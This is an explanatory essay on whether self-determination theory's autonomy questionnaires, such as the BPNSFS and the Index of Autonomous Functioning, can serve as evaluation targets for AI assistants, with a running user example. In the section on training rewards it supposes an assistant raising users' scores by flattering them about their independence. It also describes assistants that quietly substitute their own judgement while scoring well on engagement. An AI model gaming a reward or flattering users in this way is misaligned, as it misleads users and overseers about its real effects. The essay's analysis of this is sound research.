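# Can psychological measures of autonomy serve as evaluation targets for AI systems?

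## What does it mean to judge an AI system by its users' autonomy?

Autonomy, in the everyday sense, means running one's own life. Psychologists have tried for decades to measure it, mostly by asking people how freely chosen their actions feel. The best-known questionnaires come from self-determination theory (SDT), a theory of motivation founded by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. According to SDT, people need three things to thrive: autonomy, competence (being effective at what they do) and relatedness (being connected to others). People now ask AI assistants about their jobs, debts and marriages, and some researchers worry that this help could slowly weaken people's ability or inclination to decide for themselves. Researchers, companies or regulators could therefore use the questionnaires as an evaluation target, meaning a measure by which they judge an AI system.

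Suppose Ruth starts consulting an assistant every day in January. She asks it how to answer her manager, whether to pay off a loan or build up savings, and what to say to her partner after an argument. In December she retakes an autonomy questionnaire that she filled in at the start. Her score has gone up, and she says she feels freer. The assistant may have helped her get away from a bad manager and sort out her debts, but she may also have become less able to write a difficult email by herself. Her score might well be the same whether or not she had lost that ability.

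### Autonomy is not independence

*Supporting human autonomy in AI systems* (Calvo, Peters and colleagues) applies SDT's definition of autonomy to technology. In this definition, autonomy is a sense of willingness and volition in acting, and people act autonomously when they endorse what they do, or would endorse it. Autonomy therefore depends on why a person acts, and *Building a Science of Motivated Persons* (Ryan, Deci and colleagues, 2021) arranges motives along a continuum from controlled to autonomous. At the controlled end, Ruth keeps to a budget because her partner will be angry if she doesn't. A little further along, she does it to avoid feeling ashamed. SDT still counts this as control because she experiences the shame as pressure, even though it comes from inside her. She acts more autonomously once she accepts that saving matters, and more so when saving fits with the other things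 she values. At the autonomous end, she keeps a budget because she enjoys it.

Autonomy in this sense doesn't require Ruth to manage alone. *Autonomy in adolescence* (Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste, 2024) recounts how psychologists first understood adolescent autonomy as independence, and how a long dispute about detachment showed that they needed a separate concept of volitional functioning, which is what SDT means by autonomy. *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (2003) found that autonomy was associated with well-being across its 559 participants from South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States, which counts against the suspicion that autonomy is only a Western taste for self-reliance. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) points out that the distinction matters in practice for assistive technology, because a user can choose to rely on others and stay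 autonomous, while someone forced into self-reliance is independent without being autonomous.

SDT's autonomy also differs from the sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling one's own actions and their effects. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* gives the example of flipping a light switch, seeing the room brighten, and feeling that you caused it. If Ruth's manager dictates an apology and she types it word for word, she keeps her sense of agency but not her autonomy.

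Having many options is also different from having autonomy. If an assistant offers Ruth twelve savings plans, she may still pick one because she feels pressured, while someone with a single acceptable option can take it wholeheartedly. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* argues that researchers in human–computer interaction often mistake autonomy for control or choice, and a large review of that field supports this. In *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) reviewed 161 papers from 32 years and found researchers using "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably for the feeling of being responsible for an outcome, for material influence over a situation, and for outcomes that fit a person's values. Few of the papers defined either word. Readers therefore need to check what the researchers asked before they can interpret a claim that an interface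 "raises autonomy".

### Willing delegation

If dependence can be willing, we can't tell whether Ruth's dependence on the assistant is bad for her autonomy by measuring how much she hands over to it. Calvo and colleagues note that people may endorse giving control to a technology, and may also object to being forced to keep it. For example, someone who hates booking flights gives up no control she wanted to keep when she hands the job to an agent.

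People seem to have fairly definite views about which tasks they would hand over to AI. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each respondent rated one task from every area. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than matters of mental health, physical health or professional work. Those who worried that automation would take the fulfilment out of a task wanted less automation. In their own words, many favoured letting the AI do much of the work while they kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. Respondents were reacting to written scenarios, so the results show what people expect to endorse, which may not match how they feel after a year of delegating.

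Who initiates the handover also seems to matter. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites earlier work by Adam and colleagues suggesting that people feel more in control and more satisfied when they initiate it themselves. They may push back when the system initiates it.

Pressure can make people feel less autonomous in delegating work to AI, even when nobody forbids them from doing it themselves. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students said the work they had relied on AI to do was empty and hollow, and one called the AI a "massive crutch". The researchers think that project deadlines left some students feeling that they had little control over their own actions. They applied SDT afterwards to interpret the students' accounts, so the study provides no autonomy scores. The accounts are consistent with a warning from Calvo and colleagues that a person can appear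 to opt into a technology willingly and still feel controlled by it. A user who says "I use it more than I'd like to" is reporting reduced autonomy.

Two users with identical usage logs may therefore differ completely in autonomy as SDT defines it, and the most direct way to tell them apart is to ask them. This is the best argument for questionnaires, and anyone who proposes an alternative has to answer it.

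### What erosion covers that experience does not

The worry about AI assistants concerns how people make decisions and act, as well as how they feel. In *Responsible Personalisation*, a paper on robots that adapt to individual users, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) define the erosion of autonomy as a gradual reduction in a user's "capacity, opportunity, or motivation to make decisions and act independently", caused by the robot's personalised help. The definition is easy to apply to a chatbot, although they argue that a robot's physical presence can make its influence stronger.

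Ruth would lose capacity if she could no longer work out for herself whether a loan is affordable. She would lose opportunity if the assistant showed her only the options it ranked highest, or acted before she had considered the matter. She would lose motivation if she could still do the sums and had the chance to, but no longer bothered. None of these losses requires coercion. Andriella and colleagues attribute erosion to over-assistance, robots that take too much initiative, and designs that minimise the user's effort. They draw the ethical line between support, which increases what a person can do, and substitution, which replaces the person's judgement or action.

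The phrase "act independently" brings back the idea of independence, which SDT's definition of autonomy excludes. Read strictly, the wording would count Ruth happily handing over her flight bookings as erosion. A more defensible reading is that erosion happens when people become less able, less free or less inclined to decide and act for themselves *where they would want to*. Even on that reading, an SDT questionnaire doesn't measure most of what the definition covers, because it records only felt autonomy, or how autonomous a person reports being. Of the three parts of erosion, motivation comes closest to this. Ruth may misjudge the other two, since capacity is what she can do when the assistant is switched off and opportunity depends partly on her circumstances.

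The capacity part deserves attention because some evidence suggests that using AI can weaken people's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, cites a clinical study of doctors who used AI to help find tumours. After several months, their ability to detect tumours without the AI was about 6% lower. Users sometimes notice such a loss, as the young adults who answered the questionnaire in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) connected dependence on chatbots with the atrophy of their abilities. But that study records what people perceive, and noticing a decline in general is easier than judging one's own.

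SDT's founders would object to reducing autonomy to a feeling. Ryan and colleagues call it "more than merely a subjective phenomenon" and describe it as a way of functioning that also appears in physiology and behaviour, though they note that researchers have often assessed motives by self-report. Bradshaw and Ryan write in *Autonomy Deeply Considered* that a few self-report items can often assess autonomy effectively but can't capture the full breadth of the construct. Calvo and colleagues' working definition of autonomy in technology requires a feeling of willingness, an absence of pressure, and an absence of deception or deliberate misinformation. Ruth can report on the willingness and the pressure, but not on whether the assistant has successfully deceived her.

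How serious the mismatch is depends on the definition of autonomy. Bengio and colleagues treat autonomy as a capacity for self-rule that combines authenticity and agency. Authenticity means having values and motives that are really one's own. Agency here means having the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices, which is broader than the *sense* of agency. Competence, in the form of understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports both. If Ruth can no longer plan her finances, she has lost some autonomy under this definition. Under SDT's definition, she has primarily lost competence, which is a separate need, so her autonomy score could stay high without any error in the scale.

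### Constructs, scales and scores

Two terms from psychological measurement help keep these problems apart. Autonomy is a *construct*, a quality that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from people's answers or behaviour. A *scale* is the instrument they use to measure it, usually a set of statements that people rate by how true each is of them. Researchers then average or sum the ratings into a score. The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS), a 24-item SDT questionnaire with two autonomy subscales, is a common example.

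*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that is not random measurement error. With a reliability of 0.8, a fifth of the variation between people's scores is random error. Researchers often estimate reliability with a statistic called alpha, which rises when people's answers to the different statements correlate more strongly.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the construct that the scale's makers say it measures. A scale can be reliable without being valid. If Ruth's answers mostly followed her general cheerfulness, they might be consistent and still be weak evidence about her autonomy. Validity also depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from the score. Ruth's score may be good evidence that she experiences her choices as her own, but poor evidence that she could make them unaided. AI benchmarks have a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues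 report that many fail to measure the capability they are meant to assess, for instance because a model can reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut.

Unlike a benchmark, an autonomy scale assesses people. The assistant's own answers to the statements would reveal nothing about Ruth, so an evaluator has to treat the AI system as an *intervention* on its users, much as a medical researcher treats a drug. The evaluator needs to estimate the difference between Ruth's score in December and the score she would have had without the assistant, or with a different one. The rise in her score since January doesn't measure that difference, because she may also have changed jobs or left her partner. Evaluators therefore need a comparison group, ideally formed by random assignment. They also need to specify which users they mean, since an assistant that increases one person's autonomy may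 make another more dependent.

### Four uses of the same number

Suppose that a scale does its job reasonably well. How much weight it can bear depends on what people do with the score.

The lowest-stakes use of an autonomy measure is as a research outcome. For example, a university team might assign volunteers to different assistants and compare their autonomy scores some months later. The developers may not know about the study, and nobody has tuned a product to the questionnaire.

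A company might instead use the score as a monitoring indicator, surveying a sample of users every quarter and investigating when the average drops. It could also monitor conversations directly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, includes a scheme for rating how far users hand over their judgement. A conversation can reach the "moderate" level when the user repeatedly asks what to do, typically three or more times, and the AI recommends particular actions instead of helping the person think the decision through. This catches reliance that Ruth might never report, but it can't show whether she delegated willingly, which is what matters in SDT. Both kinds of monitoring add some pressure, because managers don't want the results to get worse.

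The pressure to produce a good score grows when the score becomes a condition for release. A developer might ship a new model only if users' scores in a trial stay within a set margin of the old model's. Because the launch date then depends on the result, staff have reasons to choose a favourable group of users, a short trial or a wide margin, none of which changes the assistant's behaviour.

The most demanding use of the measure is as a training reward, where an automated process adjusts the model towards whatever raises the score. Better support for Ruth's decisions might raise it, but so might telling her every evening how independent she has become. Training will favour the first over the second only if the reward distinguishes them. Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people use it as a target, therefore applies here. Bengio and colleagues make the general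 point that the mathematical objectives used in training often capture only part of what developers intend. Evidence that a scale worked well in an ordinary study is weak evidence that it would stay valid as a reward, because nothing in the study was pushing the answers away from the construct.

An assistant that erodes autonomy can still be hard to spot when the score is left out of training. Andriella and colleagues point out that behaviours that erode autonomy, such as anticipating users' wishes and sparing them effort, tend to score well on measures of engagement, compliance and efficiency. The same behaviours that should cause concern could make Ruth's assistant look excellent on a product dashboard. Andriella and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure autonomy, self-efficacy (people's belief that they can manage a task) and retained skill directly and over time.

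### What evaluators lack

Few people can yet judge an AI system by its users' autonomy. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues list several gaps in the evidence on AI and human autonomy. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for interactions between people and AI, and it is difficult to assess in practice. Independent researchers have limited access to real interaction data, including data from chatbots and companion apps, so they can seldom check how these systems affect users. Few studies follow people for long enough to reveal cumulative effects, although early examples are appearing. Without such studies, policymakers struggle to tell a temporary adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change in how people decide. Researchers also lack methods for detecting or measuring effects on society as a whole. If many people lost autonomy, the combined effects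 might, for instance, leave people less able to oversee AI systems in critical sectors, though Bengio and colleagues call such possibilities highly speculative.

SDT can help most with the first of these gaps because it offers a worked-out definition and ready-made questionnaires, which are a good part of its appeal to anyone who wants to evaluate AI systems soon. It doesn't give evaluators access to a company's conversation logs or shorten the year that Ruth's case takes to unfold, during which the developer may well replace the assistant she started with.

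## What do self-determination theory's autonomy questionnaires measure, and how well?

SDT researchers have developed many autonomy questionnaires, and the main ones have people judge different things: how free their life feels at the moment, what kind of person they are, or why they do one particular thing. Ruth's score could change on one and stay the same on the others, so an evaluator needs to know what each one covers before choosing. Academics may use the questionnaires on the Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Downloadable Questionnaires* page for free, but commercial use requires the center's written permission.

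### How the BPNSFS works

Even Murphy, Watts and colleagues (2023), who are among the sharpest critics of the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS), describe it as the dominant self-report measure of the three needs.

Eight of its 24 statements concern autonomy. Four measure autonomy satisfaction, and for these Ruth would rate how true it is that she feels choice and freedom in what she undertakes, that her decisions reflect what she really wants, that her choices express who she is, and that she has been doing what interests her. The other four measure autonomy frustration. Two of them are "I feel pressured to do too many things" and "My daily activities feel like a chain of obligations", and the other two are about feeling forced to do things she wouldn't choose and feeling that she *has to* do most of her activities. In the standard version, she answers from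 1 (completely untrue) to 5 (completely true), and the researcher averages the four answers in each subscale, so changing one answer by one point moves the subscale score by 0.25.

*Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2014) introduced the scale. An earlier three-item measure of autonomy satisfaction had a reliability of only 0.47 among Chinese adolescents, so the researchers assembled 42 statements, half from older scales and half new. They had 1,051 university students in the United States, China, Belgium and Peru rate the statements, and kept those whose ratings grouped together as intended in all four countries.

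Two of the statements that Chen and colleagues dropped, about having "a real say" in things and doing them "my own way", fitted badly in the Chinese sample. They suspected that in Chinese these phrases suggest independence, which SDT distinguishes from autonomy. Dropping them was right under SDT's definition, but it also removed the two statements that came closest to measuring whether Ruth still takes part in her own decisions.

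### How precise the scores are

In the original samples, alpha for autonomy satisfaction ranged from 0.69 in China to 0.82 in Belgium, and alpha for autonomy frustration ranged from 0.71 in the United States to 0.77 in Peru and Belgium. Later studies mostly report similar or slightly better values. *Parental Autonomy Support, Parental Psychological Control and Chinese University Students’ Behavior Regulation* (Wei, Teo and colleagues, 2022) reports 0.79 and 0.77 among 287 students. *Mixed-methods research of motivational processes in workers’ adoption of healthy behavior* (Ishii, Sumita and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.80 for both subscales among 94 Japanese employees.

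*From the Basic Psychological Needs Satisfaction to Intrinsic Motivation* (Vergara-Morales and Del Valle, 2021) reports the weakest result, a reliability of 0.61 for autonomy satisfaction among 580 first-year students in Chile, against 0.77 for competence and 0.75 for relatedness. This is a composite reliability, which is calculated from a statistical model of the answers, so it is only roughly comparable with the alphas from other studies. Taken at face value, it means that nearly two-fifths of the variation in students' autonomy scores was measurement error.

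Even the better reliability figures leave a lot of uncertainty about one person's score. The typical error in an individual's score is the standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − reliability). Among Wei and colleagues' students, the standard deviation of autonomy satisfaction was 0.81, so the typical error was 0.81 × √0.21, or about 0.37 points. If Ruth's true score were 3.5, she could easily score anywhere between 2.8 and 4.2. Averages over hundreds of users are much steadier because the random errors largely cancel out. The BPNSFS is therefore better suited to comparing groups of users than to measuring Ruth's autonomy satisfaction.

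It is also hard to say whether 3.5 is a low score. In *The Validation of the Norwegian Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale*, Van der Kaap-Deeder, Sanchez and colleagues (2022) noted that the scale still lacked norms (typical scores in a population) and set out to supply them for Norway. Without norms, an evaluator can tell that one group of users scored lower than another, but not whether either score is low enough to cause alarm.

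### Comparing countries

An AI company might want to compare users in different countries, but the evidence supports some comparisons better than others. Chen and colleagues established metric invariance across their four countries, meaning that a given difference in underlying autonomy changes the answers by the same amount in each. Researchers can therefore compare how strongly autonomy is associated with, say, well-being. To compare averages, they also have to show scalar invariance, meaning that people with equal autonomy give equal answers whichever country they are from. Without it, Peruvian students' higher average on autonomy satisfaction (4.24, against 3.42 for Chinese students) might only reflect a greater readiness to agree with favourable statements about themselves.

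A workplace version of the scale comes close to meeting this standard in two languages. *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Need Frustration at Work Scale* (Olafsen, Halvari and Frølund, 2021) tested it on three Norwegian samples and one American sample, and found only partial invariance because a few statements functioned differently between samples. Those statements all concerned competence or relatedness, not autonomy, and the autonomy items had a good average alpha of 0.86. These results don't show that the statements keep the same meaning for one person over a year of using AI.

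### What else moves the score

A measure of autonomy should rise and fall with the things that support autonomy, and the BPNSFS does this to some extent. In Olafsen and colleagues' Norwegian samples, how supported employees felt by their managers correlated at 0.52 to 0.61 with autonomy satisfaction, but only at 0.21 to 0.26 with competence satisfaction. So the autonomy items seem to measure something about being managed well that the competence items don't.

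Autonomy scores also reflect things other than autonomy. In Chen and colleagues' data, autonomy satisfaction correlated at 0.61 with competence satisfaction and 0.59 with life satisfaction. These correlations were about as strong as the one with autonomy frustration (−0.58), which is supposed to measure the other side of the same need. SDT predicts that people whose needs are met will be happier, so the correlation with life satisfaction isn't a defect in itself, but it makes the score hard to interpret when a product improves people's lives in several ways at once. Students who were more satisfied with their finances also reported more autonomy (a correlation of 0.35). If Ruth's assistant sorts out her debts, her autonomy score may rise along with her mood, regardless of who made the decisions.

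Chen and colleagues asked students how much they wanted more autonomy in their lives, which is one way to measure whether people care about it. Autonomy satisfaction was associated with well-being about equally strongly whether or not the students wanted more autonomy. These results don't support another argument a company could make, that a low score doesn't matter if its users don't care about autonomy. The students were surveyed only once, so the study can't show that autonomy caused the well-being.

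### Is frustration more than low satisfaction?

Psychologists disagree about whether the autonomy satisfaction and autonomy frustration subscales measure two things or one. Van der Kaap-Deeder, Soenens and colleagues (2020) argue for two in *Manual of the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS)*, giving the example of a child who isn't especially interested in a school task but isn't acting against her will either. Ruth might feel the same indifference towards a form that the assistant helps her fill in, whereas an employer who forced her to use the assistant would frustrate her autonomy. On this view, frustration implies low satisfaction but not the reverse, and the two scores should have only a moderate negative correlation.

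Murphy and colleagues analysed eight samples and concluded that the BPNSFS probably doesn't measure frustration validly. They attribute the split between satisfaction and frustration mainly to the direction of the wording. All the satisfaction statements are favourable and all the frustration statements are unfavourable. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which raises their scores on both subscales. This weakens the negative correlation between the subscales and makes them look more separate than they are. Such answers occurred in Olafsen and colleagues' American sample, from which they removed 78 of 513 respondents for impossible inconsistencies, such as completely agreeing with two opposite statements.

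A 2025 replication by Payne and Schimmack has since supported Murphy and colleagues. FORRT's *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scales*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the study as successful. Payne and Schimmack found that the scale measures three "bipolar" needs, each running from frustrated to satisfied, and they warned against drawing conclusions from differences between satisfaction and frustration scores.

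Those who treat satisfaction and frustration as separate rely heavily on factor analysis, a method for finding groups of statements that people answer alike. They compare a six-group model (satisfaction and frustration for each need) with a three-group model (one group per need). On an index of fit where 1 is perfect and 0.90 is usually acceptable, Chen and colleagues got 0.93 for six groups and 0.87 for three. Olafsen and colleagues got 0.95 and 0.66 in their American sample. But these comparisons can't settle the dispute, because if wording affects people's answers, a three-group model that ignores wording will fit badly even when frustration is just low satisfaction. A fair comparison would include the effects of favourable and unfavourable wording in the three-group model.

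The correlations vary a great deal. In *How Can Students Feel More Vital Amidst Severe Restrictions*, Martinek, Carmignola and colleagues (2021) gave the German version to 1,849 students in Austria and Germany during the pandemic. Satisfaction and frustration of the same need correlated between −0.76 and −0.92, which means the two scores shared between 58% and 85% of their variation. Scores that overlap this much are hard to interpret as measures of separate experiences. The researchers still kept the six groups, but the alternative they tested merged the needs and kept satisfaction separate from frustration. They didn't test the alternative the critics propose.

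*Polish Adaptation of the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale* (Kuźma, Szulawski and colleagues, 2020) found a correlation of only −0.34 between autonomy satisfaction and autonomy frustration among 272 adults, much weaker than in the German analysis. Part of the gap arises because the German analysis removes random error, but correcting for it brings the Polish correlation only to about −0.41. Even so, the low correlation is a poor argument that satisfaction and frustration are separate experiences, because in the same data autonomy frustration correlated at 0.70 with *competence* frustration, and autonomy satisfaction at 0.73 with competence satisfaction. The statements grouped more by whether they were favourable than by which need they were about, as the wording explanation predicts. This pattern isn't proof of that explanation, since someone in a miserable job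 might have all three needs frustrated at once.

The best argument for keeping frustration separate is that it seems to predict different things. In Chen and colleagues' study, need satisfaction predicted life satisfaction and vitality, while need frustration mainly predicted depressive symptoms. Olafsen and Marescaux (2025), in *The bare necessities*, found that employees needed both autonomy satisfaction and low autonomy frustration for well-being. Wording could again be part of the explanation, since questionnaires about life satisfaction use mostly favourable statements and those about depression use mostly unfavourable ones. Physical measures avoid this problem. Kuźma and colleagues cite a 2011 study that linked need frustration to an immune protein in athletes' saliva. That study is evidence that frustration is real, but it predates the BPNSFS, so it is little evidence of whether the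 questionnaire's statements capture it.

Someone evaluating an assistant should put little weight on a gap between the two subscales. Random assignment would help by spreading people who agree with everything across both groups, but it wouldn't show what the frustration statements measure. One way to avoid the dispute is to reverse the frustration answers, so that a 5 becomes a 1, and average all the answers together. *Web-Based Formal Versus Informal Mindfulness Programs for University Students*, a randomised trial, did this with all 24 statements and reached alphas of 0.92 to 0.94. That reliability is excellent, but the average no longer measures autonomy, because Ruth's score could rise if she felt closer to her friends. Averaging only the eight autonomy statements would avoid that problem.

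### Fewer chores and less judgement

Suppose Ruth's assistant now answers routine emails, compares insurance policies and plans the week's meals. She has less to do, so she agrees less with "I feel pressured to do too many things" and with the statement about a chain of obligations, and her autonomy frustration falls. This is a real benefit, and it counts as one under SDT if the chores had felt like pressure. But suppose the assistant has also begun to decide which emails deserve an answer and how much cover she needs, and she accepts whatever it proposes. The frustration subscale would not detect this, because each decision the assistant takes over leaves her with one less thing to do.

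The satisfaction statements are closer to the worry, but they can also miss it. Ruth can agree that her decisions reflect what she really wants when the assistant has guessed her wishes correctly, when she has talked herself into its suggestion, or when months of suggestions have changed what she wants. She may not count the insurance policy among "her decisions". She would agree less with the statement about choice and freedom if she noticed the assistant nagging her or blocking her options, but probably not if it quietly put one option at the top of the list.

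### The Index of Autonomous Functioning

Netta Weinstein, Andrew Przybylski and Richard Ryan published the Index of Autonomous Functioning in 2012 to measure autonomy as a personality trait. People rate 15 statements, in three groups of five, from 1 (not at all true) to 5 (completely true).

The first group measures authorship, the sense of being the author of one's actions and acting in line with who one is, as in "My decisions represent my most important values and feelings". The second measures interest-taking, the readiness to look at one's own feelings and reasons with curiosity, as in "I often reflect on why I react the way I do". The third measures susceptibility to control, the tendency to act because of pressure from other people or oneself, with statements such as "I often pressure myself". A high score on the third group indicates less autonomy, so researchers reverse it before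 combining the three.

Weinstein and colleagues found that people answered the statements consistently. In diary studies, people with higher scores also reported that their needs were better satisfied and that they had more autonomous reasons for what they did each day. This is useful evidence because it connects a general self-description to reports about particular days, although both rely on self-report.

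The BPNSFS has no counterpart to interest-taking, which may be the part of the index most relevant to AI. If Ruth used to lie awake wondering why an argument with her partner upset her, and now asks the assistant and accepts its explanation, she has lost some of the habit this subscale is meant to measure. But she may agree more strongly that she likes to explore her feelings, because she talks about them more than ever and the statements don't distinguish between working out an explanation and reading one.

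The statements about susceptibility to control miss less. They cover guilt, shame and the wish to please, so a companion app that made Ruth feel guilty for logging off could raise her score. But the score wouldn't reflect influence that people don't feel as pressure. For example, Ruth can take the assistant's first suggestion every time without any of the shame or self-pressure that the statements describe.

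### Causality orientations

The General Causality Orientations Scale, an older instrument that Deci and Ryan published in 1985, measures autonomy indirectly. People read about short situations and rate how likely they would be to react in each of three ways. In one situation, they have been offered a new position at their company. Wondering whether the work will be interesting indicates an *autonomy* orientation, and wondering whether the position pays more indicates a *control* orientation. Worrying that they won't cope with the responsibility indicates an *impersonal* orientation, a tendency to feel that events are beyond their influence. Each person gets a score for each orientation and can score high on more than one.

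The format makes it less obvious which answer is the good one, which could help if a developer had reasons to want good answers. But the scale measures what people habitually look for in a situation, and an assistant would have to affect Ruth deeply to change that. It also offers her only three reactions to the job offer, none of which is asking the assistant what to do.

### Reasons for acting and the relative autonomy index

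Self-regulation questionnaires ask why a person does a particular activity. The possible reasons follow SDT's continuum of motives from controlled to autonomous. In the questionnaire that Vergara-Morales and Del Valle used, students rate reasons for studying from 1 to 7. "Because it's fun" is an intrinsic reason, and wanting to learn new things is an identified one, meaning that the student values the activity. Studying to avoid feeling guilty is an introjected reason, and studying because one is supposed to is an external one. Other versions ask why people put effort into their jobs or why they would start a healthy diet.

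Researchers often combine the four averages into a single number, the relative autonomy index:

2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external

Suppose Ruth rates her reasons for keeping a budget from 1 to 7 in January. She doesn't enjoy it much (intrinsic 2), but she thinks it's important (identified 5). She would feel fairly ashamed if she stopped (introjected 4), and her partner puts some pressure on her (external 3). Her index is 2 × 2 + 5 − 4 − 2 × 3 = −1. The index can run from −18 to 18, so her score is slightly on the controlled side of the midpoint. If by December she enjoys budgeting more (3), still finds it important (5), and feels less shame (3) and less pressure (2), her index rises to 2 × 3 + 5 − 3 − 2 × 2 = 4.

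Suppose instead that the assistant has taken over the budget and Ruth no longer cares about it. She isn't interested in it, doesn't think it matters that she does it, and feels no shame or pressure, so she answers 1 to everything. Her index rises by a point, to 2 + 1 − 1 − 2 = 0, because she no longer has reasons of any kind. Someone who answered 7 to everything would also get 0. The index measures the balance between autonomous and controlled reasons, not their strength, so a torn person and an indifferent one can get the same score.

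The main criticism of the index concerns its weights, which place the four types of reason on a single continuum with fixed distances between them. One point of external pressure therefore always cancels two points of thinking the activity important. This is a particular problem for introjection. Martinek and colleagues describe how researchers have split it into working for the sake of pride and working to avoid shame, because the first goes with higher well-being and the second with lower. The formula subtracts both equally. In Olafsen and colleagues' American sample, employees with more autonomy satisfaction also reported *more* controlled motivation (a correlation of 0.29). The researchers traced this to introjection, especially the statements about striving for approval and pride. If those reasons are closer to the autonomous end than the formula places them, the index will count some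 of Ruth's pride in managing her money as a loss of autonomy.

The weights also magnify random error. If the errors in the four averages are independent and equally large, the error in the index is √(4 + 1 + 1 + 4), or about 3.2, times as large. An error of 0.4 in each average would produce an error of about 1.3 in the index, so a one-point rise like Ruth's could easily be noise.

Reporting two scores is safer than reporting the index, though it doesn't solve the problem of introjection. Olafsen and colleagues combined intrinsic and identified reasons into autonomous motivation, and introjected and external reasons into controlled motivation. If each is a simple average, Ruth's January answers give 3.5 on both, and her indifferent December answers give 1 on both. The evaluator can then see that she has disengaged from her budget, which the index had shown as a small improvement.

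These questionnaires can also lose their meaning in translation. When Ishii and colleagues used one about diet and exercise in Japan, its subscale for amotivation (having no real reason to act) had an alpha of just 0.34 for diet. They note that people in Japan read some of its statements as describing pressure. An evaluator trying to detect indifferent users like Ruth would need this subscale to work.

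### Traits, periods and single activities

How quickly an assistant could move any of these scores depends on the stretch of life that the questions cover.

| Instrument | What Ruth rates | What it covers | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Causality Orientations Scale | Her likely reactions to imagined situations | A trait | What she habitually looks for in a situation |
| Index of Autonomous Functioning | How she generally acts and reflects | A trait | Her habits and her picture of herself |
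| BPNSFS, general version | How free or pressured she feels | Her life at present, or a set period | Her life as a whole, including parts without AI |
| BPNSFS, versions for one area | The same feelings at work or in a relationship | One area of life | Her experience of that area |
| BPNSFS, diary and situational versions | The same feelings on one day or in one situation | A day or an episode | That day or episode |
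| Self-regulation questionnaires | Her reasons for doing something | One activity | Why she does it |

The BPNSFS appears three times because researchers change its instructions freely. Ishii and colleagues asked people how true each statement was at that point in their lives, while participants in the mindfulness trial answered about the last two weeks. *Context Matters*, a study of music students, put the words "When I am in this music class" before the statements. The manual includes versions for romantic partners, sports coaches and astronauts, and researchers have also adapted SDT scales to technology use.

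Scores on the short-term versions can change quickly. Van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues describe an experiment in which adolescents read about parents making a request in a controlling, neutral or supportive way, then reported how frustrated their autonomy would be. The phrasing affected their answers. An evaluator could test an assistant's phrasing the same way and have results in an afternoon. But those results would cover only one exchange, and the fear about AI concerns the effects of hundreds.

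Trait scales have the opposite weakness. If Ruth's score on the Index of Autonomous Functioning hasn't moved after three months, the assistant may be harmless, or three months may be too short to change how she describes herself. But scores on scales that ask about life at present are apparently almost as stable as scores on trait scales. Kuźma and colleagues gave one of these, the general BPNSFS, to 158 students twice, about a month apart, and the two sets of scores correlated between 0.63 and 0.79, depending on the subscale. For causality orientations, which are supposed to be a trait, the usual figure is about 0.74 over two months.

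The general BPNSFS is a reasonable compromise in timing, but it covers so much of Ruth's life that a new manager could easily affect her score more than anything the assistant does. A self-regulation questionnaire is much more specific, but it stops making sense once she has handed the activity over, because she can't say why she keeps a budget if she no longer keeps one. A version of the BPNSFS for one area of life avoids both problems. Researchers could ask Ruth to rate the eight autonomy statements under a heading such as "When I make decisions about money". She could still answer after delegating the budget, and her manager, at least, wouldn't affect the score.

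## What do other psychological measures of autonomy and agency add?

A version of the BPNSFS about money decisions would still measure only how free Ruth feels when she makes them. Psychologists outside SDT have used "autonomy" and "agency" to mean other things, such as standing up to social pressure or having a say over one's job. Some of their measures could detect changes in Ruth that SDT's questionnaires miss, but researchers designed most of them for pressure from other people, and they work less well when the influence comes from software.

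### Resisting other people's opinions

Carol Ryff's scales of psychological well-being have six parts. The part she calls autonomy measures how far people hold to their own standards and resist social pressure. *Physical activity and sedentary behavior profiles among prisoners in an open prison* gives the three autonomy statements from a short version. One is "I tend to be influenced by people with strong opinions", and agreeing with it counts against autonomy. The other two are about trusting one's own opinions when most people disagree and judging oneself by one's own values.

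Suppose Ruth's sister is good with money and Ruth gladly follows her advice. This can count as autonomous under SDT, but Ruth would lose points on Ryff's subscale for being easily influenced. Someone who contradicts everybody to prove a point could score high on Ryff's subscale while acting under inner pressure, which counts as control under SDT.

If Ruth no longer trusts an opinion until the assistant has approved it, her score on this subscale may fall even if her BPNSFS score doesn't. But the statements are about *people* with strong opinions. If Ruth deferred to the assistant on everything, she could still stand up to her family because it had told her she was right, and her score would go up.

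A high score on the subscale is also poor evidence of freedom to act. The prisoners averaged 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint. Prisoners can hold firm opinions even though they have little freedom.

The three-statement version is too imprecise for most purposes. *Disease Acceptance and Eudemonic Well-Being Among Adults With Physical Disabilities*, which used a Polish translation, reports an alpha of only 0.50. Ryff's original instrument had 20 statements for each part, according to *The 18-item Swedish version of Ryff’s psychological wellbeing scale*. A standard formula predicts what happens to a reliability of *r* when a scale becomes *k* times as long with statements of the same quality:

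new reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

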